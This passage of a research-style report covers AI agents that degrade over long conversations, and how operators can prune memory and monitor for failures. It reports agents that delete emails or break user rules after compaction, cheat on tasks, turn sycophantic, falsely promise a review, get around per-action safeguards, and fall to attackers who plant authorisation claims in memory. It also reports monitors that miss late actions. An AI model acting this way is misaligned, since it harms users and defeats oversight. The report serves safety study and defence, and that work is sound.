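Compression might leave a summary that mentions the archive folder but not the rule. Interference might cause a search to return a colleague's rule, which allows deletion. If the user suspends the rule for an afternoon and then restores it, a revision fault might lead the agent to still act on the suspension. If the model is replaced, the new one might drop the rule the next time it rewrites the store.

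A lost restriction is harder to notice than a lost fact. If an agent forgets a library number, the user sees a wrong answer, but if it forgets a rule against deleting files, it keeps working and the user finds out only once the files are gone. A search can also miss a restriction that is still stored, because a request to tidy a folder, for example, doesn't mention any rules. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar problem with facts. Accuracy fell when they replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on the same information, and most of the wrong replies still looked complete.

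Other researchers have directly tested how compacting the context affects restrictions. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without approval. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

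Restating the restriction after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. A likely reason it didn't reach zero is that compaction can also change the goal. One summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, and a reminder of the restriction doesn't correct that error.

In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), restoring a rule's exact wording worked better than relying on the compacted history. Chen gave seven models nine tasks, each with a rule such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the rule was in the context, but after compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. Three other models checked 81 compacted histories for the rule. The agents broke it in 40% of the 63 cases where it was missing and in none of the 18 where it remained. Putting the exact rule back after compaction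 reduced violations to zero for all seven models and took about 47 tokens.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data, by only 6. Models often refuse to break such norms even when nobody has stated them. Compaction is therefore most dangerous for rules that exist only in the text, including most restrictions that an individual user sets.

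Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so 30% is probably too high for a system that allows longer ones. In a separate test, cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured an average of only 17%. The difference may arise because Wang and colleagues inserted a single restriction into about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated text, whereas real users' instructions usually concern the work in hand. Even in the real sessions, compaction lost 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the requests for features. Salle and colleagues suspect that restrictions are lost because a model writing a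 summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them.

They also gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. Losses build up because each summary is based on the previous one. More frequent compaction had no measurable effect on task scores for the two models with the largest contexts, so an operator who watched only the scores wouldn't notice the missing rules. However, the lost rules don't explain why agents cheated in these tests, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

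### Stored profiles and agreement

A memory store can also make an agent too agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user might have done something wrong.

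Each model answered without history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short profile that a model had extracted from them. The table gives each model's sycophancy rate without history and the change in percentage points when it had the full conversations or the profile.

| Model | No history | Full conversations | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
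| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the full conversations it was based on. Compressing a history therefore doesn't necessarily reduce its effect on behaviour. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the profile's information about the user. Giving the model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the two effects.

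Conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Some of the effect of a long history therefore doesn't come from personal details, and pruning them wouldn't remove it.

Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, so they built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research. They measured agreement rather than refusal, but agreement matters for safety when a user holds a delusional belief or plans something dangerous. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* lists possible remedies, including models that choose relevant memories more carefully, warnings when a model agrees too much, and more control for users over how a model uses their personal details.

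Stored preferences can also bias an agent's judgment in the opposite direction. In further tests by Liang and colleagues, some users had asked for kindness after a painful event. Notes from those sessions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to prefer the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Other users had complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. Notes from those sessions led Claude Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Each preference was reasonable when the user expressed it, but the models kept applying it to unrelated work. *PersistBench* (2026) tests 18 models for memories that leak into unrelated tasks and for memories that increase agreement.

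### When the history contains the warning

These results favour deleting a lot, but a memory store may also hold a disclosure that should make the agent careful, such as a mention of suicide in an earlier chat. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to carry such warnings into later chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier conversations. They cover only acute situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from general personalisation, and OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time", though the announcement doesn't give a duration. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context it might need and how long the model should consider it.

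In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI again gave no starting rates. It had also trained the model to use earlier context more carefully, so the summaries may not account for the whole improvement. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

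Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is harder to interpret because it could reflect trivial slips in most summaries or serious errors in a minority. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, for example, about 83% could have scored 5 and 17% scored 1. A false note that someone has threatened violence could make the agent suspicious of an innocent user in every new chat until the note expires.

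Attackers can also exploit an agent's forgetting. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Cisco Talos study of prompt records recovered from attackers' computers. The attackers had divided harmful projects among several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. Some had also stored a general claim of authorisation in the agent's memory, where it influenced every later session. The records show that the practice works in real attacks, but not how common it is or how often it fails.

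Frequent resets would make this kind of attack easier, because each new session would begin without evidence from the earlier ones. OpenAI's safety summaries don't yet cover such attacks. The company said it might extend the method to areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Even an agent with a complete history may not notice a pattern that builds up slowly. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6-luna about values that had changed 30 times, with the whole history in its context. It gave the current value correctly 83% of the time, but the number of versions only 6%. No one seems to have tested whether models also miscount warning signs. If they do, software that records each sign with its date would be more reliable than a model reconstructing the pattern from old conversations.

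### A procedure for pruning

No published study has tested a complete pruning procedure for safety, so the one below combines results from separate experiments. The operator starts by saving a copy of the context and the memory store, then sorts the text by what would happen if the agent lost it.

| Kind of text | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Restrictions and permissions | Keep the user's exact words, the date and the task they apply to, outside any summary |
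| Signs that someone may be in danger | Keep a short factual note in a separate store with an expiry date |
| Facts that change, such as a deadline | Keep the current value and its date, and delete old values unless the history matters |
| Progress on a project and general background | Summarise |
| The agent's own unsafe replies and failed attempts | Delete, after recording any warning sign in the user's request |
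| Guesses about the user's character | Delete |
| Preferences from one occasion | Keep the occasion in the note, or let the preference expire |
| Unconfirmed claims of authority | Delete, and ask for confirmation when it matters |

Wang and colleagues found that keeping restrictions apart from the summary preserved more than 90% of them. They had a model extract the restrictions and add them to the context after compaction. Chen's results suggest that this needn't make agents overcautious, since agents with the exact rule in place completed 99% of the actions it allowed.

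Expiry dates prevent old notes from accumulating. Candea and colleagues similarly recommended giving certain stored data on servers a long lease, after which the system could delete or archive it. But a restriction shouldn't expire silently, because the user may still be relying on it. The agent can ask whether it still applies.

The operator then tests the result on copies, using the same requests with an empty store, the old store and the pruned store. The failure rates might look like this.

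| Failure | Empty store | Old store | Pruned store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 3% | 12% | 4% |
| Broken restriction | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Missed warning sign | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Needless refusal | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Pruning has removed most of the harmful help here without weakening the restrictions, but the agent now misses three times as many warning signs. An operator who tested only for harmful help would have chosen the empty store, which is much worse in two other respects. To find the cause of the missed signs, the operator can put the relevant note directly into the context. If the agent then responds well, the fault is in the pruned store or the search. If the note is missing from the store, the operator should restore it from the saved copy and run the tests again.

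The tests should be realistic tasks rather than questions such as "What are my rules?", because an agent may recite a restriction but still fail to apply it. Some tasks should fall outside the scope of the stored permissions, to check that the agent doesn't apply them too widely. If 59 restrictions in different histories all survive pruning, the operator can be 95% confident that the true loss rate is below 5%, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

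The operator should test several rounds of summarising on a copy of the memory before relying on the method, because losses build up when a model summarises its own summaries. The operator should repeat the test before a new model takes over the memory. If the new model's summaries omit restrictions, the old model can keep writing the summaries while the new one answers the user.

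## Monitoring deployed agents for aging

Tests on copies of an agent show how it ages in conversations the tester thought of, but real users have conversations the tester didn't anticipate. The operator of a deployed agent can estimate the hazard at each age from live conversations and may be able to step in before a failure. But live data is harder to interpret because users start and end conversations for their own reasons, and when a failure is rare, most alerts about it are false.

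### What to record

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Conversation age at every reply, in turns, tokens, sessions and stored memories | The operator doesn't know in advance which measure matters |
| The first safety failure and its kind | The hazard counts only first failures |
| Every reset and what triggered it | The age returns to zero, though the user's aims don't change |
| Every compaction | The summary may have dropped a restriction |
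| Every change of model | A jump in failures at the change isn't aging |
| Why the conversation ended | The user may have left because of a failure |

The model can change in the middle of a conversation. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* describes a router that OpenAI introduced to move GPT-4o conversations on sensitive topics to GPT-5. If a conversation switches at turn 60, it should count toward GPT-4o through turn 59 and toward GPT-5 from turn 60 on. Counting it toward GPT-5 from turn 1 would credit GPT-5 with 59 safe turns that GPT-4o produced.

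Few conversations last long, so it's better to group the ages into bands than to plot one point per turn. For each band, the operator divides the number of first failures by the number of turns in conversations that had not failed before. The figures might look like this.

| Age in turns | Turns with no earlier failure | First failures | Hazard per 10,000 turns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
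| 1 to 10 | 800,000 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 11 to 50 | 400,000 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| 51 to 200 | 100,000 | 30 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.3 |

The hazard triples here, and the difference is too large to be chance. A person should confirm each failure before it enters the table. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 1 safe reply in 1,000 as unsafe and the true hazard is 1 in 10,000, about ten of every eleven recorded failures will be false alarms, and the plot will mostly show the judge's errors.

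No developer appears to have published a table like this from live use. In October 2025, OpenAI published some safety figures from live use, but Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company hadn't explained in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and hadn't committed to regular updates. OpenAI also warned that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones, so outsiders can't use them to follow a trend.

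### Who stays and who leaves

People in distress may talk for longer than others and so make up more of the older conversations, which could still explain the rise in the table without any aging. Plotting each kind of conversation separately helps, but only with differences the operator has recorded.

Failures can also affect how long a conversation lasts. Suppose 1,000 conversations reach turn 40 with no earlier failure. Ten have a recorded failure at that turn, and 50 others end abruptly. The hazard is 1% if none of the 50 users left because of an unsafe reply, and 6% if all of them did and the judge missed every one of those replies. Reading the last exchanges in a sample of the 50 conversations would narrow this range.

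Some failures may instead keep users talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, apparently the same logs that Johnson and Huo studied. A language model labelled the messages, and its agreement with the researchers was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the researchers' agreement with one another (0.61). Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such messages often appeared near ones in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

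A chatbot that professes love may be breaking a safety rule and also giving the user a reason to stay, so conversations with failures may last longer. Suppose that 10% of conversations have a failure at turn 5 and none fail later. If 20% of the failed conversations reach turn 100 and only 10% of the others do, about 18% of the conversations at turn 100 will contain a failure, nearly double the original share, even though there were no new failures. The hazard isn't inflated in this way because it counts only first failures.

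Moore and colleagues suggest that these topics could cause long conversations or result from them, and that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns. Their logs aren't enough to determine which of these is happening. Everyone in the sample reported harm, so the logs also can't be used to estimate how often such conversations go wrong among ordinary users.

The operator's interventions distort the record too. If an alert resets the riskiest conversations just before they would have failed, the log will contain few failures at high ages, and the agent will seem to have stopped aging. Better alerts make this distortion worse. An operator can avoid it by saving a copy of the conversation at each alert and continuing that copy with a simulated user and no reset.

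Copies also help control for differences between users. With the users' permission, the operator can run the usual tests on copies of real conversations at several ages. For ordinary projects, the operator could instead offer each user a new chat at a randomly chosen turn. It would then compare everyone who received an early offer with everyone who received a late one, whether or not they accepted. Because the timing is random, the two groups should have similar users. Nobody should run this experiment on people in crisis.

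### A warning two turns ahead

Li and colleagues turned their survival model of wrong answers into an alert. At each turn t, they calculated the risk of a failure in the next two turns, given that there had been none so far:

Risk(t) = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

If the model predicts that 90% of similar conversations get past turn 10 and 81% get past turn 12, the risk at turn 10 is 1 − 0.81 / 0.90, or 10%. The system raises an alert when the risk exceeds a threshold.

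The alert of Li and colleagues can do better than a fixed turn limit because their model uses the subject, the difficulty of the question, the language model and how far the user's messages have drifted, as well as the conversation's age. If the prediction depended only on age, every conversation would cross the threshold at the same turn. They compared this alert with a simpler one based on drift alone, using 140 held-out conversations of up to eight rounds.

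| | Survival-based alert | Drift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the failure, in the 88 conversations that failed | 76% | 62% |
| Any alert, in the 52 that didn't fail | 19% | 32% |
| Average round of the first alert when a failure followed | 3.3 | 3.9 |

When the survival-based alert came before a failure, the median lead was two turns. The alert beat drift alone on every row, so the extra information was useful. But the 19% is only 10 of 52 conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%.

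The alert predicted wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that the same signals predict harmful help or a missed crisis. Li and colleagues also ran the alert on finished conversations and never used it to intervene. A live system can use only the turns so far. If their drift features summarised whole conversations, as the model description suggests, some alerts may have relied on messages the user had not yet sent.

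### One correct alert in 250

In the test set, 67 of the 77 conversations with an alert later failed (87%), but 63% of all test conversations failed. If the same alert were used on 100,000 conversations in a real service and 1 in 1,000 failed, there would be only 100 failures to detect.

| | Fail | Don't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 |
| Conversations with an alert | 76 | 18,981 |

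The share of alerts that are correct is

76 / (76 + 18,981) ≈ 0.4%

or about 1 in 250. The alert hasn't become any worse at telling conversations apart. A conversation with an alert is still four times as likely to fail as the average one, but four times a very small risk is still small. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 19% to below 0.08%.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more failures. Li and colleagues chose their threshold on training data, using a score that balances the share of failures caught against the share of alerts that are correct. When most conversations in the data fail, this method tends to select a low threshold, so an operator would need to choose a new one for live use.

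False alerts are more likely in long conversations because there are more turns at which one can occur. If the 19% false-alert rate comes from an equal, independent chance at each of eight turns, about 93% of safe conversations would have a false alert within 100 turns.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an example, since nobody has published the true rate of safety failures. For comparison, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, as Platformer reported. These figures count users in distress, and the model may have responded well to many of them. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation a week, the alert would flag about 152 million conversations. At one minute each, checking them would take more than 60,000 people working full time.

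### What a false alert costs

Whether to act on an alert depends on the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile if

p × e × c_f > c

where p is the share of alerts that are correct, e is the share of those failures that the response prevents, c_f is the cost of a failure and c is the cost of the response. Suppose that a failure costs 50, a reset costs 1 and a reset always works. With 1 correct alert in 250, each reset saves 50 / 250 = 0.2, a fifth of what it costs. A reminder of the rules that costs 0.01 and prevents only a quarter of the failures saves 0.05, or five times its cost. Automatic resets therefore need either much better alerts or failures at least 250 times as bad as a reset.

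Missing a suicide risk is probably more than 250 times as bad as making an ordinary user explain a project again. But a reset also does more harm to a person in crisis than to an ordinary user, and 249 of the 250 resets would interrupt someone whose conversation wasn't about to fail. A fixed turn limit doesn't avoid this problem, because it interrupts every conversation that reaches it, while the alert interrupts about one in five.

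Before acting on an alert, an operator can check it without the user noticing. The software copies the conversation, adds a difficult test request to the copy and samples 20 replies. Suppose a conversation about to fail gives an unsafe reply to this request 20% of the time, and any other conversation 1% of the time. If the operator acts only when at least two of the 20 replies are unsafe, about 71 of the 76 correct alerts remain, but only 320 of the 18,981 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 0.4% to 18%. No study seems to have tried this, and the gain depends on how much the two groups' rates of unsafe replies actually differ.

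The check has to be quick because the median lead is two turns, so half of the warned conversations fail within two turns of the alert. A human reviewer would often arrive too late to prevent the failure but could still help the user.

### From single actions to whole runs

An agent that works alone for hours needs different monitoring because there may be no user messages from which to measure drift. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for very long tasks behaved when some of the company's staff used it. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post to the code-sharing site GitHub.

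OpenAI's existing safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. They missed problems because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result that nobody would approve. A persistent model can also learn what the checks overlook. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

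OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and it acknowledged that the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in a replay. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often.

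Part of the trouble came from the model's persistence rather than from aging. Earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle, while this one kept trying, so it had more opportunities to do something unwanted. The better evidence of aging is that training the model to remember its instructions on long runs kept it aligned for longer. But OpenAI published no failure rates by length of run, and it changed the training and the monitoring together, so either could have caused the improvement in live use.

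Letting the user decide whether to continue makes sense when the agent is writing code, because the user set the restriction and can see that the agent broke it. It makes much less sense when the user shares the agent's false belief.

### The Brooks transcripts

Over about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced a user, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages.

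The tools were classifiers for studying users' emotional well-being, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released publicly in March 2025. Adler ran them on the transcripts afterwards. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that the results came from a sample of 200 messages and that OpenAI had never committed to using the classifiers in practice. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

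These figures show that software available at the time could detect the pattern. They don't show that it could have distinguished Brooks from other users, because that depends on how often the same classifiers flag harmless conversations. If ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly in 70% of ordinary chats too, 85% would be a weak signal. The figures also don't show aging. Adler would have had to plot the flags by turn to show that, because a chatbot that agreed with everything from the first message would produce the same 85%.

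Adler told Nolan (2025), for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

The human part of the system also failed, in a way that a better classifier would not have fixed. After ChatGPT falsely promised a review, Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. According to Adler, Brooks described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called him. When he asked for escalation, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried again with more evidence, and still saw no sign that anyone able to act had read it.

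According to Nolan, another chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped Brooks. Gemini had not taken part in the weeks of agreement, so asking it was a little like running a fresh-start control. But Gemini was also a different model, and we can't tell from one case whether the missing history or the change of model made the difference.

### Does the monitor age too?

A language model that monitors an agent reads the same growing text as the agent, so it may degrade for the same reasons. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that leading models used as monitors miss dangerous actions more often when the actions come late in a long transcript.

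Monitors may also raise more false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* found that in a simulated bank-transfer task, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. Raising the alert threshold in response would let more malicious runs through without removing the worst false alarms.

If a monitor misses a larger share of failures as a conversation gets longer, it can hide a rise in the agent's failure rate. Suppose the true hazard rises from 1% early in a conversation to 1.5% later, while the share of failures the monitor detects falls from 90% to 60%. The recorded hazard is 0.9% at both ages, so the agent doesn't appear to be aging. To check for this, the operator can insert the same known failures into copies of harmless conversations at different ages and measure what share the monitor catches. Dividing the recorded hazard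 by the detection rate at each age gives a less biased estimate of the true hazard, as long as the inserted failures are about as hard to notice as real ones.

A monitor is easier to rejuvenate than an agent because no user depends on its memory, so the operator can give it a fresh context for every check. Moore and colleagues did something similar when they had a model label each message with only the three previous messages as context. The model read about as many messages at the thousandth turn as at the tenth, so the length of the conversation alone couldn't make its labels worse. However, a monitor that reads only four messages at a time can't detect a danger that builds up over hundreds of messages.

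*Paranoid Monitors* proposes a way to cover a long run with a short input. One step extracts the relevant facts into a ledger, and a separate step judges the ledger. For every model tested, this restored a clear gap between the scores of malicious and harmless runs in contexts above 50,000 tokens. For a chat agent, the ledger could hold dated entries such as restrictions, threats or concessions. The extraction step could still omit something important, so the operator has to test it the same way as a memory summary.

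Monitors can also become outdated when the agent's model changes. Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, and position on the Assistant Axis could serve as a similar warning sign. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) trained probes for four safety-relevant conditions on two models, then applied 12 kinds of update to the models without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, had little effect on the probes. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often made them much worse. This kind of aging depends on the number of updates rather than the length of a conversation, and it could affect every conversation as soon as the model is updated. The operator should therefore retest each probe before releasing an updated model.

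### Which response, and when

Because so many alerts are false, it makes sense to start with the least disruptive responses and escalate only when the evidence is stronger. The triggers below are inferences from separate studies, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Response | Trigger | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the rules | A risk alert, a compaction, or a long stretch since the rules last appeared | A few extra tokens |
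| Prune | Removing a particular reply or note from a copy makes the agent safer | Some lost information, which the operator can restore |
| Reset with a recap | After both steps, copies still give more unsafe replies than a fresh start does | The user has to explain things again |
| Hand over to a person | A sign of immediate danger, a user's report of serious harm, or an irreversible action that may break a restriction | A reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy |

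Restating the rules takes so little effort that a weak alert is enough to justify it. Rules can lose their effect even when they are still in the context. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), a coding agent with written instructions for checking software passed 8 of 10 runs when the context was about 11,000 characters long and 3 of 10 when it was about 299,000. Ten runs at each length are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the task tested thoroughness rather than safety, but a reminder might correct this kind of loss.

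The user can also trigger a simple intervention. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a chat interface with a live "fatigue index", which combines signs such as the model paying less attention to the original prompt. When the index crosses a threshold, the user can choose a remedy, such as making the model pause to review its own output. The index tracks loss of coherence, and a fluent reply can still be unsafe, so a low reading doesn't show that the model is behaving safely.

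The operator needs evidence about a particular piece of text before pruning it. A general risk alert doesn't provide that, so the operator has to try the deletion on a copy first.

A reset should wait for a natural break if it can. Adler recommended gentle nudges towards new sessions. In the Straight Arrow News article *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that chatbots should offer more chances to pause or stop instead of suggesting more help at every turn. An agent that doesn't prompt the user to continue may need fewer resets. After a reset, the new chat should receive the user's restrictions and any safety summary.

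Cases of immediate danger should go to a person or a crisis service without waiting for reminders and resets to fail. An operator can test this handover before launch by sending in reports like the ones Brooks wrote and timing how long each takes to reach someone with the authority to act.
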